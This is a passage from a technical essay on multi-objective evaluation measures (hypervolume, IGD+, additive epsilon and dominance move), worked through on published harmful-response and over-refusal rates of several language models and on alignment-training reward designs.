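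With two objectives, the reference point affects only the hypervolume contributions of the two end points in a set. An inner point's own contribution is a rectangle bounded by its neighbours, so it does not depend on the reference point. If a model has only two published operating points, both are end points, so the reference point affects both contributions.

Ishibuchi and colleagues propose choosing the reference point (r, r) so that evenly spaced points on a straight front all make similar contributions to the hypervolume. For n such points running from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the spacing is 1/(n − 1). An inner point contributes the square of the spacing, and an end point contributes the spacing times (r − 1). These are equal when r = 1 + 1/(n − 1), which is 1.1 for eleven points and 1.5 for three. With two points there are no inner points, so any r above 1 meets the requirement.

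Auger and colleagues studied optimal μ-distributions, the sets of μ points that have the largest possible hypervolume on a given front. Researchers had disagreed about which sets score highest. Some thought hypervolume was higher for points on convex stretches of the front, others for points at its ends, and others for evenly spread points. Auger and colleagues' results also cover weighted hypervolume, in which some parts of the region count more than others.

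On some fronts, depending on the slope at the ends, no finite reference point is far enough away for the best set of μ points to include the extreme points. This result contradicted the belief that a reference point just beyond the nadir would always be enough. On the other fronts, any reference point slightly worse than the nadir is enough once μ is large enough, but the required μ may be very large, so the guarantee is of little use for a model with two or three configurations.

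### What alignment papers do

Papers on training language models for several aims at once often report hypervolume. The scores in these papers usually come from reward models, which have no fixed worst value, so there is no equivalent of (100, 100) and researchers have to choose a reference point some other way.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, trained Llama 3.1 models to balance aims such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Their reference point consists of the worst values they observed across all their experiments. They call it the nadir, but a true nadir ignores dominated points, so one failed training run could move their reference point without moving the true nadir.

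Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, also pool the results of all methods, but move the reference point out by a tenth of the range on each objective. They say this is for numerical stability, but it also lets the points with the worst values add to the hypervolume. Their model follows a preference written into the prompt, such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful", and they tested it at eleven settings, so its frontier is much better known than those of the Claude models. On one set of prompts, it had a hypervolume of 10.59, compared with 9.48 for the closest rival method. These numbers cannot be compared with hypervolumes from other papers, because the reference point depends on the five methods that Lee and colleagues tested.

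*APEX* (2026) uses two reference points to evaluate an image generation model trained for legible text, human preference, image quality and aesthetics. The main results use the untrained base model's scores as the reference point, and the new method has 10.9 times the hypervolume of a baseline with fixed weights. The analysis of training uses scores from early in training instead, and the ratio is 3.2. According to the paper, the base model's scores make the gains from training easy to see, while the early scores better show later progress.

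The two ratios also come from different sets of points, since one uses only the final models and the other uses ten checkpoints from each training run. But the effect of the reference point can be isolated using the paper's figures: applying the early-training reference point to the same final scores reduces the ratio from 10.9 to about 2.3. A more distant reference point adds area to both models, which makes the ratio smaller, so saying that one model has "ten times the hypervolume" of another means little without giving the reference point.

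The base-model reference point also gives a hypervolume of zero to any model that scores below the base model on even one objective. In *APEX*, a model trained only for legible text raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92 and improved on human preference. Its hypervolume was still zero, because its image quality was 4.06 against the base model's 4.07 and its aesthetic score was also slightly lower. With the early-training reference point, it would have had about half the hypervolume of the fixed-weight baseline.

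*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) used hypervolume to compare programs that manage a language model's prompts and answers. The objectives were accuracy, safety and the number of tokens used (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The efficiency score falls to zero at 1,632 tokens, the 95th percentile of all the paper's results. The paper's own method had the highest hypervolume, 0.481, and a rival called DSPy had only 0.181 because it used so many tokens. But DSPy's high accuracy gave it slightly more volume that no other method covered, 0.0104 against 0.0098 for the paper's method, so a method with a low hypervolume can still offer trade-offs that the others don't.

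### Rewards that multiply two scores

When a set has only one point, its hypervolume is the area of a rectangle, which is the product of its side lengths. *APEX*'s main results are hypervolumes of this kind, each the product of a final model's improvements over the base model.

OpenAI's training reward for GPT-5 multiplies an answer's helpfulness score by its safety score. This product is the hypervolume of the two scores measured from (0, 0), so OpenAI's researchers also chose a reference point, though they didn't present it as one.

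The choice of reference point affects which answers training encourages. An answer with a safety score of 0.9 and a helpfulness score of 0.4 gets a reward of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and so does an answer that scores 0.6 on both. If a developer regarded any answer with a safety score below 0.5 as worthless and measured safety from there, the safer answer would get 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, more than twice the other answer's 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

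*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes in its training reward the square root of the product of two scores, one for how well an exchange serves the user and one for how well it serves the model. Both scores include penalties, such as one for the length of the answer. Taking the square root doesn't change the order of the answers, so the result is the same ranking as the area of a rectangle whose sides are the two scores. Zhu and colleagues prefer this to a sum because it falls to zero if either score does, and because it rewards raising the lower score more than raising the higher one. Both properties depend on using zero as the reference point for each score.

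### Scores that change when a rival joins

Pooling results to find a reference point also makes a model's score depend on which other models are included. If an analyst compares Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 using the worst observed values as the reference point, as Tan and colleagues do, that point is (5.33, 0.59) and Fable 5 leads by 1.32 to 1.22. If the analyst then adds an invented model with a single operating point at (20, 0.5), the reference point moves to (20, 0.59) and Fable 5.1 leads by 9.87 to 9.83.

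Nobody has retested either Claude model. The rival isn't a serious option, because each Claude model has an operating point that beats it on both rates. Adding this rival wouldn't move a true nadir, but adding one that no other model dominates could. Mukherjee and Tanjim's token scale has the same weakness, since adding a method that uses many tokens could raise the 95th percentile and therefore every other method's efficiency score.

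For a series of model versions, this makes pooled reference points a poor choice. Each release could change the scores of all earlier versions and even their ranking. A fixed reference point avoids the problem, but someone has to pick it in advance, and for the two Fable models that choice can determine which one scores higher.

Some researchers avoid a reference point by using a reference set, a collection of good points that stands in for the true front. Inverted generational distance (IGD) is the average distance from each point in the reference set to the nearest point in the set under evaluation, so lower is better. Plain IGD uses straight-line distance, which also counts differences on objectives where the evaluated point is better than the point in the reference set. As a result, IGD can rank a set above another set that dominates it.

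A modified version, IGD+, counts only shortfalls. For a point z in the reference set and an operating point a, with both rates to be minimized, the distance is

√(max(a₁ − z₁, 0)² + max(a₂ − z₂, 0)²).

IGD+ never gives a dominated set a better value than the set that dominates it, though it can give the two the same value.

Because the true front is unknown, the reference set has to come from the results. Tan and colleagues, who use plain IGD, pool the points from all the methods they tested and keep those that no other point dominates. For Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, this keeps all four operating points. Each model is at distance zero from its own two points. Fable 5.1 falls short of Fable 5's points by 0.33 and 0.01, for an IGD+ of 0.34/4 = 0.085. Fable 5 falls short of Fable 5.1's points by 0.01 and 0.25, for an IGD+ of 0.065, the lower and therefore better score.

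Adding Mythos 5's API point from the same table, (2.91, 0.03), enlarges the reference set because none of the four points dominates it. IGD+ rises to 0.130 for Fable 5.1 and 0.082 for Fable 5, so the order stays the same but the gap more than doubles. Adding a hypothetical model at (1, 0.30) instead would reverse the order, with 0.076 for Fable 5.1 and 0.110 for Fable 5, because Fable 5.1 has a point close to the added one.

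Adding a strong model to the comparison can change another model's pooled IGD+, while adding a weak one can change a hypervolume measured from the worst observed values. Li and Yao warn that different reference sets can easily lead to inconsistent comparisons. Fixing the reference set in advance would keep old scores stable, but someone would have to choose a set of target points instead of the single bad point that hypervolume needs.

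## The epsilon indicator and the limits of scoring each set alone

An analyst can compare two approximation sets directly, without a reference point or a reference set. The additive epsilon indicator, which Zitzler and colleagues proposed, measures how much worse one set would have to become before the other weakly dominated it.

### How far one set falls short of another

Take two approximation sets, A and B, and add the same amount ε to both rates of every operating point in B. The indicator I(A, B) is the smallest ε after which A weakly dominates B. With rates in percent, ε is in percentage points, and a lower value is better for A. In symbols,

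I(A, B) = max over b in B of [ min over a in A of [ max(a₁ − b₁, a₂ − b₂) ] ].

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The innermost maximum is the amount by which a point a falls short of a point b on whichever rate is worse for a. The minimum picks the point in A that comes closest to covering b. The outer maximum then picks the point in B that A finds hardest to cover. (A multiplicative version uses ratios instead of differences.)

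Fable 5.1 has operating points at (0.47, 0.34) on claude.ai and (5.33, 0.00) on the API, and Fable 5 has points at (0.46, 0.59) and (3.06, 0.01). The shortfalls are:

| Point to cover | Shortfall of the other model's claude.ai point | Shortfall of its API point | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, claude.ai | 0.01 | 4.87 | 0.01 |
| Fable 5, API | 0.33 | 2.27 | 0.33 |
| Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 0.25 | 2.59 | 0.25 |
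| Fable 5.1, API | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Fable 5.1 therefore falls short of covering Fable 5 by 0.33 points, the larger of 0.01 and 0.33. Fable 5 falls short of covering Fable 5.1 by 0.25 points. Both values are differences in over-refusal rates. The 0.33 is the gap between Fable 5.1's 0.34% on claude.ai and Fable 5's 0.01% on the API, and the 0.25 is the gap between the two models on claude.ai.

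### What the two values prove

The signs of the two values show exactly how the sets stand under dominance. Zitzler and colleagues give these conditions, each of which works in both directions:

| Values | Relation between the sets |
|---|---|
| I(A, B) is below 0 | For every point in B, A has a point that is better on both rates |
| I(A, B) is 0 or below, and I(B, A) is above 0 | A is better than B |
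| Both are 0 | A and B are the same set |
| Both are above 0 | A and B are incomparable |

So the values of 0.33 and 0.25 prove that Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 are incomparable. The same calculation for all four Claude models with two operating points gives:

| Shortfall of | Against Fable 5.1 | Against Fable 5 | Against Opus 5 | Against Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | – | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
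| Fable 5 | 0.25 | – | 0.12 | −0.27 |
| Opus 5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | 0.66 |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 1.07 | – |

The two negative values show how far the Fable models are ahead of Sonnet 5. For example, Fable 5 would still cover Sonnet 5 if all four of Sonnet 5's rates fell by 0.27 points.

When both values are positive, their sizes can still be informative. Fable 5 needs an allowance of only 0.12 points to cover Opus 5, while Opus 5 needs a full point to cover Fable 5, so Fable 5 nearly dominates Opus 5. The evidence for preferring Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is much weaker. Fable 5 needs 0.25 points to cover Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.1 needs 0.33 to cover Fable 5, but the order reverses if the halfway mixture of each model's two configurations counts as a third operating point. The mixtures are at (2.90, 0.17) for Fable 5.1 and (1.76, 0.30) for Fable 5. Fable 5.1's mixture is closer to Fable 5's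 API point than its original configurations are, so its allowance drops to 0.16, while Fable 5's stays at 0.25.

### Why separate scores are not enough

Unary indicators such as hypervolume score each set by itself. Zitzler and colleagues proved that, with two or more objectives, no finite number of unary indicators can identify all the pairs in which set A is better than set B and only those pairs, whatever rule is used to compare their values. This limit applies even to combinations of indicators that measure different qualities, such as closeness to the ideal and spread.

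The proof works by counting. No point dominates another on a falling straight line in the chart of the two rates, so any collection of points from the line is a valid approximation set. The line has as many points as there are real numbers, and a set always has more subsets than members, so there are more of these collections than real numbers, even counting only those with at least two points. But k indicators turn each collection into a list of k real numbers, and there are only as many such lists as real numbers, so two different collections, A and B, must have identical scores.

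Since A and B differ, one of them, say A, contains a point z that the other lacks. A also has at least one other point, so A is better than the set containing only z, and a correct rule must give that result. B has the same scores as A, so the rule must also give the result that B is better than the set containing only z. That is false, because B has no point that weakly dominates z.

The argument applies only to sets of unlimited size, and published sets of data on language models are limited. Zitzler and colleagues show that if every set has a fixed maximum number of points, one number per set is enough to compare them. For example, Fable 5.1's four rates, written with five digits each, can be joined into 00047000340053300000. A rule that splits such numbers back into rates and compares those will decide every case correctly. But the joined number is only a code, so a larger one doesn't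 mean a better or worse model.

Their other theorem rules out such codes and is closer to how people use scores. It requires that one point weakly dominate another exactly when it scores at least as well on every indicator. Even for single points, this takes at least as many indicators as there are objectives. With two rates, for example, the API points of Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 are incomparable, but any single score puts one level with or above the other, which wrongly implies weak dominance. Two scores are enough for single points, because the two rates themselves can serve as the scores.

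Unlike hypervolume, some unary indicators can prove that one set is better than another, but only in easy cases. For example, one could record each set's lowest and highest rate. If A's highest rate is below B's lowest, every point in A beats every point in B. Fable 5.1 is better than Sonnet 5, but this test doesn't show it because Fable 5.1's highest rate (5.33) is above Sonnet 5's lowest (0.59).

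An infinite set of indicators used together would also work, such as one for each point on the chart that records whether a set weakly dominates that point. This amounts to shading the dominated region, so a reader can see from a plot what no short list of ordinary scores can convey.

### What pairwise comparison gains and costs

The epsilon indicator avoids these limits because it uses both sets at once. Zitzler and colleagues recommend it for general comparisons, partly because it has a clear meaning and takes little computation. It also doesn't require choosing a reference point, and adding a third model can't change the values for the first two.

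Comparing t models with the epsilon indicator takes t(t − 1) values, while scoring each set alone takes only t, so the table for four Claude models has 12 entries.

Those values don't always give a ranking either. Suppose three models have one configuration each and are tested on three error rates. X scores (0, 2, 4), Y scores (3, 0, 2) and Z scores (1, 3, 0). X falls short of Y by 2 and Y falls short of X by 3, so X is ahead of Y. Y is ahead of Z by the same margin. But Z falls short of X by only 1, while X falls short of Z by 4, so Z is ahead of X. Such a cycle can't occur with two rates and one point per model, because the model with the smaller shortfall always has the lower sum of rates. The four Claude models don't form a cycle either, and their order is Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

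An analyst can get one number per model by measuring every set's shortfall against the same reference set. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes this conversion for cases where the true Pareto front is known. The resulting indicator has the same limits as other unary indicators. With a single target at (1, 1), for example, the points (4, 2) and (4, 3) both fall short by 3, although the first dominates the second. Comparing the two points directly reveals the dominance, because the first has a shortfall of 0 against the second, while the second has a shortfall of 1 against the first.

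### Working from published changes

The formula for epsilon contains only differences between rates. If each model has a single operating point, a developer can therefore publish the changes between two versions without the rates themselves, and readers can still compute both values. Google's model cards provide changes of this kind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a model card from September, adds a third pair of models to the two that Google DeepMind compared in July. With text safety violations and unjustified refusals as the objectives, the shortfalls are:

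| Newer and older model | Change in violations | Change in refusals | Shortfall of the newer | Shortfall of the older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite | −8.14 | +5.32 | 5.32 | 8.14 |
| 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 1.35 |
| 3.8 Flash and 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +1.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The September pair is incomparable, like the two from July. The newer model comes closer to covering the older one in the first two rows, but not in the last. A change in one measure is enough to set a minimum shortfall. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, that model's text violations rose by 1.17 points from Gemini 3.6 Flash, so it falls short of 3.6 Flash by at least 1.17 points, whatever happened to refusals.

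Hypervolume can't be computed from changes alone. Suppose the older Flash-Lite model violated the policies on 10% of prompts and refused 5% without good reason. With a reference point of (100, 100), the newer model's hypervolume would be larger by 251. If the older model still violated the policies on 10% of prompts but refused 50% without good reason, its hypervolume would be larger by 115. The epsilon values would be 5.32 and 8.14 in both cases.

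When each model has several configurations, the changes in rates no longer give the exact shortfall, only an upper bound. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the rates changed by (+2.27, −0.01) on the API and by (+0.01, −0.25) on claude.ai, so Fable 5.1's shortfall is at most 2.27, the largest increase. The true value is 0.33, because Fable 5.1's claude.ai point comes closer to Fable 5's API point than Fable 5.1's API point does. The 0.33 figure assumes that the user can switch configurations. For a programmer who uses the API without a system prompt, the shortfall is 2.27.

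### Chaining values across versions

Developers usually compare a new model with its recent predecessors, so a reader may want to know how it compares with a much older one. Epsilon values give a bound. For any three sets,

I(A, C) ≤ I(A, B) + I(B, C).

To prove this, take any point c in C. By the definition of I(B, C), B has a point b whose rates are each at most I(B, C) above those of c. Likewise, A has a point a whose rates are each at most I(A, B) above those of b. The rates of a are therefore each at most I(A, B) + I(B, C) above those of c. Because this is true for every c, an allowance of I(A, B) + I(B, C) is enough for A to cover all of C.

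Suppose a developer never releases a version that falls short of the previous one by more than 0.1 points. After ten updates, the newest version falls short of the original by at most one point. If the shortfall is zero or negative at every update, the newest version weakly dominates the original.

The bound can be exact or very loose. Sonnet 5 falls short of Fable 5 by 0.95, and Fable 5 falls short of Fable 5.1 by 0.25. The sum, 1.20, equals Sonnet 5's true shortfall against Fable 5.1, but going through Opus 5 instead gives a bound of 1.07 + 0.99 = 2.06. For Fable 5.1's shortfall against Sonnet 5, going through Fable 5 gives a bound of 0.33 − 0.27 = 0.06, while the true value is −0.25. A reader who had only the two shortfalls in that last sum could not tell that Fable 5.1 is better than Sonnet 5.

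Much of the slack in the bound arises when different rates determine the shortfalls of different updates. If one update raises harmful responses by 0.3 points and lowers refusals by 0.3, and the next reverses both changes, each update has a shortfall of 0.3. The bound on their combined shortfall is therefore 0.6, but the actual shortfall is zero because both rates are back where they started.

The proof also uses b twice, in the comparisons with A and with C. If the test changes between them, b has two different pairs of rates and the bound can fail. Google DeepMind revises its tests between cards, so adding its changes in text violations from 3.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash (−1.35, +1.17 and −0.4) gives an apparent improvement of 0.58 points that is unreliable. Anthropic retests older models for each card and notes that their results vary from card to card because of routine updates. Values from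 a single Anthropic card can therefore be chained, but not reliably with values from other cards.

### One gap decides the value

The main weakness of epsilon is that each value depends on one pair of points and one objective. Li and Yao illustrate this with two solutions to a problem with ten objectives, all to be minimized. The first scores 0 on the first nine objectives and 1 on the last, and the second scores 1 on the first nine and 0 on the last. The first solution is better on nine of the ten objectives, but epsilon is 1 in both directions. They also show two sets that both score 1, although one has more points and covers the front better.

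The Claude figures are a more extreme example. Fable 5.1's API point does not affect its shortfall of 0.33, because its claude.ai point is closer to both of Fable 5's points. If Fable 5.1's harmful-response rate on the API were 100% instead of 5.33%, and its over-refusal rate stayed at zero, the two values would still be 0.33 and 0.25, so an analyst who looked only at them would miss the change.

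Adding objectives can also change the indicator's value abruptly. On text violations and refusals, Gemini 3.8 Flash falls short of its predecessor by 1.1 points. Its violations in the multilingual test rose by 5.4 points, so including that test raises the shortfall to 5.4, and the change in refusals no longer affects it. *Heuristic Rectangle Splitting* (2017) loosely describes hypervolume as giving an average-case view and epsilon against a reference set as giving a worst-case view. Someone who wants to limit the largest regression in any rate may prefer the worst-case view, provided the objectives include every rate that matters.

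Depending on a single gap is useful when the candidates are very similar. In *IB-GRPO*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recommend exercise sequences to students. They scored each sequence on four aims: how much the student learned, how well the difficulty suited the student, whether the length was right, and how varied the sequences were. For each student, the model produced a group of sequences, and the training method compared every pair using additive epsilon. A sequence got a low reward if others in the group dominated it or came close to doing so.

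Wang and colleagues chose epsilon because sequences for the same student tend to be alike, which makes the hypervolume that each one adds negligible. Hypervolume multiplies gaps together, so if a sequence is ahead of its neighbours by 0.01 on each of four scores, the block that it alone dominates can be as small as 0.01⁴, or one hundred-millionth, while the epsilon value is still 0.01. In tests with simulated students on two data sets, the method produced larger learning gains than the rival methods.

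## Dominance move

Li and Yao proposed dominance move, the least total distance that the points of one set would have to move for that set to weakly dominate the other. It adds up the gaps between the two sets, whereas epsilon records only the largest. Like epsilon, it compares two sets directly without a reference point, and a lower value is better for the set that moves.

### The least total move

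Take two approximation sets, A and B. Suppose that someone can lower either rate at any point in A, at a cost of one unit per percentage point. The dominance move D(A, B) is the smallest total cost at which A covers B, meaning that it weakly dominates B. In symbols,

D(A, B) = min over A′ of [ sum over points i and objectives j of |aᵢⱼ − a′ᵢⱼ| ],

where A′ is any version of A, with some or all of its points moved, that weakly dominates B. The moved points are imaginary, so it doesn't matter whether any real configuration could reach them.

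Li and Yao also describe the problem as assigning each point in B to one point in A, which must cover it. A point in A that is assigned a group of B's points must move to the group's ideal point, which combines the lowest harmful-response rate and the lowest over-refusal rate found among the group and the point in A. The dominance move is the smallest total distance that A's points can move across all possible assignments.

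For Fable 5.1, at (0.47, 0.34) on claude.ai and (5.33, 0.00) on the API, and Fable 5, at (0.46, 0.59) and (3.06, 0.01), there are four ways to share out the points:

| Covers the rival's claude.ai point | Covers the rival's API point | Total move of Fable 5.1 | Total move of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai point | claude.ai point | **0.34** | 0.59 |
| claude.ai point | API point | 2.28 | **0.26** |
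| API point | API point | 4.87 | 2.60 |
| API point | claude.ai point | 5.20 | 3.18 |

The smallest total move that lets Fable 5.1 cover Fable 5 shifts only Fable 5.1's claude.ai point, by 0.01 in harmful responses and 0.33 in over-refusal, to (0.46, 0.01). Using Fable 5.1's API point to cover Fable 5's API point would require cutting its harmful-response rate from 5.33% to 3.06%, a move of 2.27 in that rate alone.

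Fable 5 needs the least total movement when both of its points move. The claude.ai point moves down by 0.25 to match Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate there, and the API point moves down by 0.01 to reach zero, for a total of 0.26. Moving only the claude.ai point to zero would also cover both of Fable 5.1's points, but it would take a move of 0.59. Fable 5 is therefore ahead, 0.26 to 0.34.

The distance is the Manhattan distance, which sums the moves along each objective, so the total doesn't depend on the order in which a point covers its group. Fable 5.1's claude.ai point can move 0.01 left to cover one point and then 0.33 down to cover the other, or the reverse, or go directly, and the total is always 0.34. With straight-line distance, going directly would be slightly shorter than going in two stages, so an algorithm could not find the total by adding up the stages.

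### The algorithm for two objectives

Checking every way of assigning the points soon becomes impractical, since ten points in each set give ten billion possibilities. For two objectives, Li and Yao found a much faster exact method. It uses the inward neighbour of a point b, which is the point in either set that could cover b with the smallest move.

1. Remove every point that another point in its own set dominates, and every point in B that A already covers.
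2. Link each remaining point in B to its inward neighbour. Linked points form groups.
3. If no two points in B are each other's inward neighbours, stop. Each group now contains exactly one point from A, which moves to cover the rest of its group.
4. Otherwise, replace each such pair with its ideal point, link that to its own inward neighbour, and return to step 3.

For the two Fable models, the method stops at the first check. When Fable 5.1 has to cover Fable 5, both of Fable 5's points link to Fable 5.1's claude.ai point. In the other direction, each of Fable 5.1's points links to a different point of Fable 5.

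The inward neighbour can also belong to B. Suppose Sonnet 5, with points at (0.80, 1.54) and (3.33, 0.59), has to cover Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's claude.ai point links to Sonnet 5's claude.ai point, at a distance of 1.53. Fable 5.1's API point is 0.59 from Sonnet 5's API point but only 0.34 from Fable 5.1's own claude.ai point, which is therefore its inward neighbour. After a Sonnet 5 point has moved 1.53 to cover the claude.ai point, it can cover the API point as well by moving another 0.34. The total is 1.87, compared with 2.12 if both Sonnet 5 points moved.

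A loop arises when B's points are closer to each other than to anything in A. Suppose an invented older model with points at (4, 5) and (9, 3) has to cover Fable 5. Fable 5's two points are each other's inward neighbours, so the links never reach the older model. Step 4 replaces the two points with their ideal point, (0.46, 0.01). Its inward neighbour is (4, 5), which can reach it by moving a total of 3.54 + 4.99 = 8.53. Li and Yao's illustration, with five points in each set, needs two successive merges before a single point of A covers the whole group.

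For sets of N points, the running time is proportional to N log N. Removing the dominated points takes most of that time. After that, there are at most N − 1 merges, and finding an inward neighbour takes about three comparisons on average because only the points between b's neighbours in B can qualify.

### Properties

The dominance move is zero exactly when A weakly dominates B, because only then does nothing have to move. It follows that A is better than B exactly when D(A, B) is zero and D(B, A) is positive, so the measure never contradicts dominance. For the four Claude models with two operating points, the values are:

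| Total move of | To cover Fable 5.1 | To cover Fable 5 | To cover Opus 5 | To cover Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | – | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.26 | – | 0.12 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 1.21 | 1.46 | – | 0.66 |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.45 | – |

Dominance move ranks the models in the same order as epsilon: Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Sonnet 5. The two zeros show that both Fable models are better than Sonnet 5, but only epsilon's negative values show by how much.

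Compliance also holds when two sets are each compared with a third. If A weakly dominates B, then A never needs a larger move than B to cover any set C, and C never needs a smaller move to cover A than to cover B. For example, Fable 5.1 needs a move of 0.25 to cover Opus 5, while Sonnet 5 needs 1.45. Adding a point to a set never increases the move it needs to cover another set, and never reduces the move the other set needs to cover it.

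Li and Yao also prove two inequalities about B ∪ C, the set that contains all the points of both B and C:

D(A, B ∪ C) ≤ D(A, B) + D(B, C)

D(A, B ∪ C) ≤ D(A, B) + D(A, C)

Once A has moved D(A, B) to cover B, it is at least as good as B, so it needs to move at most D(B, C) further to cover C as well. This means D(A, B ∪ C) ≤ D(A, B) + D(B, C). A set that covers B ∪ C also covers C, so D(A, C) has the same upper limit. A reader can therefore add dominance moves across model versions to get an upper limit, as with epsilon values. Going from Opus 5 to Fable 5 and then to Fable 5.1 gives a limit of 1.46 + 0.26 = 1.72, compared with a true value of 1.21.

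The second inequality holds because one move can cover two models. Fable 5.1 must move 0.34 to cover Fable 5 and 0.25 to cover Opus 5. The first move also covers Opus 5, so covering both requires a total move of 0.34, not 0.59.

### Tests against hypervolume and epsilon

Li and Yao compared the three measures on the pair of sets that epsilon fails to separate and the pair whose hypervolume order depends on the reference point. The values for set P come first:

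| Pair | Hypervolume (higher is better) | Epsilon (lower is better) | Dominance move (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52 and 47 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 4 |
| Second | 48 and 49 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 4 |

P has more points than Q in the first pair and dominates two of Q's points in the second. Dominance move ranks P higher in both pairs, which matches Li and Yao's judgment. But the sets in each pair are incomparable, so there is no correct order to check the measure against. The two examples were also chosen because rival measures fail on them, so they can't show how often dominance move itself fails.

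They also built pairs of sets that differed in one quality at a time. As intended, dominance move gave the better score to the set that was closer to the ideal, more evenly spaced, wider or more numerous. On a knapsack problem, in which an algorithm chooses items to pack under a weight limit, one algorithm's set had to move 1,244 units to cover the other's, while the other set, which was more diverse, had to move 285 units to cover the first.

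*Analyzing Dominance Move (MIP-DoM) Indicator for Multi- and Many-objective Optimization* (Lopes, Martins and colleagues, 2020) compares five optimisation algorithms on eight standard problems with three objectives. Over all the results, dominance move had a correlation of 0.78 with hypervolume (after reversing its sign), 0.63 with epsilon and 0.53 with IGD+. On one problem, the correlation with hypervolume was only 0.27. To get one score per algorithm, the researchers measured each algorithm's move towards a set of the best points pooled from all five. Used this way, dominance move needs a reference set, and adding another algorithm can change the scores.

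### Three or more objectives

The fast algorithm relies on a point in B always belonging in the same group as its inward neighbour, which is no longer true with three objectives. Li and Yao show this with three points in each set:

| Set A | Set B |
|---|---|
| (2.0, 2.0, 2.0) | (2.0, 1.2, 2.1) |
| (2.0, 2.2, 1.5) | (2.0, 2.1, 1.0) |
| (3.0, 1.6, 1.6) | (4.0, 1.5, 1.5) |

The inward neighbour of each point in B is the point beside it in the table, and the three moves add up to 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.6. But moving just the middle point of A to (2.0, 1.2, 1.0) covers all of B with a total move of 1.5.

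One way around this is to list every possible destination in advance. *An Assignment Problem Formulation for Dominance Move Indicator* (Lopes, Martins and Wanner, 2020) pairs each point in A with every group of points in B that it might cover. A solver then picks the combination that covers all of B with the least total movement. With n points in A and l in B, there are n(2ˡ − 1) candidates, or about 21 million for 20 points on each side, so the experiments stopped at that size. Solving the model took about 17 seconds at the median and 98 seconds at worst. The number of objectives hardly matters, because it affects only the distance calculations.

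*Dominance Move calculation using a MIP approach*, by Lopes, Martins and Wanner (2020), avoids the list by using mixed-integer programming, a standard technique for problems that combine yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities. The yes-or-no variables record which point in A covers each point in B, and the constraints allow exactly one. The continuous variables record how far each point moves on each objective, and the solver minimizes the total move. The method finds 1.5 on the three-objective example and matches Li and Yao's results on their two-objective tests.

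Running times varied widely. With 50 points and three objectives, the median was below 35 seconds on all but one test problem, but one comparison took almost 25 hours. With 200 points and ten objectives, times ranged from 2 seconds to about 50 hours. The solver is fast when one set already covers most of the other, and slow when the sets are dense and no point in either dominates a point in the other, because many different moves then have nearly the same total distance.

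Lopes, Martins and Wanner developed the model further with Kalyanmoy Deb in the MIP-DoM study that produced the correlations above. For 200 points and five objectives, their version has about 202,000 continuous variables, 440,200 yes-or-no variables and 923,400 constraints. The slowest case, with 240 points and 15 objectives, took about 208 hours.

The ranking of two sets can be clear before the solver finishes. In one comparison with 15 objectives, the first set's move was 2.950. About halfway through its run on the second set, the solver had narrowed that set's move to between 3.101 and 6.188, which proved that the first set was better.

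In that study, Lopes and colleagues also changed the definition. They considered Li and Yao's use of "weakly dominates" inconsistent with the literature, so they required the moved set to dominate B instead. A point doesn't dominate an identical point, so a moved point must now go slightly past its target. The extra distance can be arbitrarily small, so the values stay the same. Li and Yao's definition is the one Zitzler and colleagues use, and an advantage of it is that some move attains the minimum.

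Later work has focused on computing the dominance move faster. Lopes, Martins and colleagues (2022) offered an approximate version. *A Fast Dominance Move Calculation Using Mixed-Integer Programming for Many-objective Optimization* (do Val Lopes, Cruzeiro Martins and colleagues, 2026) reports a more compact exact formulation that is up to a hundred times faster on problems with 3 to 30 objectives. Computing time is not an obstacle for published language-model results. With two models and three configurations each, there are only 27 ways to assign one model's points to the other's, however many objectives there are.

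### The exchange rate inside the distance

Dominance move compares two sets without a reference point or a reference set. It still requires a judgment about how much a unit of each objective is worth, because it adds distances on different objectives, although Li and Yao say it "does not need any additional problem knowledge and parameters". Fable 5.1's total of 0.34 counts one percentage point of harmful responses as equal to one of over-refusal, and nothing in the data makes them equal.

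For models with a single operating point, this assumption settles the ranking. On each objective, the distance that a has to move minus the distance that b has to move is just aⱼ − bⱼ. Summing over the objectives gives

D(a, b) − D(b, a) = (sum of a's rates) − (sum of b's rates),

so the model with the lower sum always wins. This has a benefit, because the cycle that epsilon produced for the invented models X, Y and Z disappears. Their rates add up to 6, 5 and 4, so Z comes first and X last. But anyone who objects to adding harmful responses to refusals has the same reason to object to dominance move.

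One of Li and Yao's tests depends on weighting the two objectives equally. They made set B from set A by improving every point by 0.02 on the first objective and worsening it by 0.04 on the second. A scored better on dominance move, 0.160 to 0.320, and they took this as evidence that the measure identifies the set closer to the ideal. A user who cared three times as much about the first objective as about the second would consider B the closer set.

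Lopes and colleagues say one advantage of MIP-DoM is that it doesn't require normalization (rescaling the objectives to a common range). The solver runs without it, but the objective with the largest numbers can then dominate the total. When the same researchers later built a tool to explain dominance moves, they rescaled every objective to run from 0 to 1 "to ensure a fair and consistent comparison" (*An EXplainable Approach to Dominance Move (X-DoM) for Multi- and Many-Objective Optimization*, Lopes, Martins and colleagues, 2026).

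### The number of points

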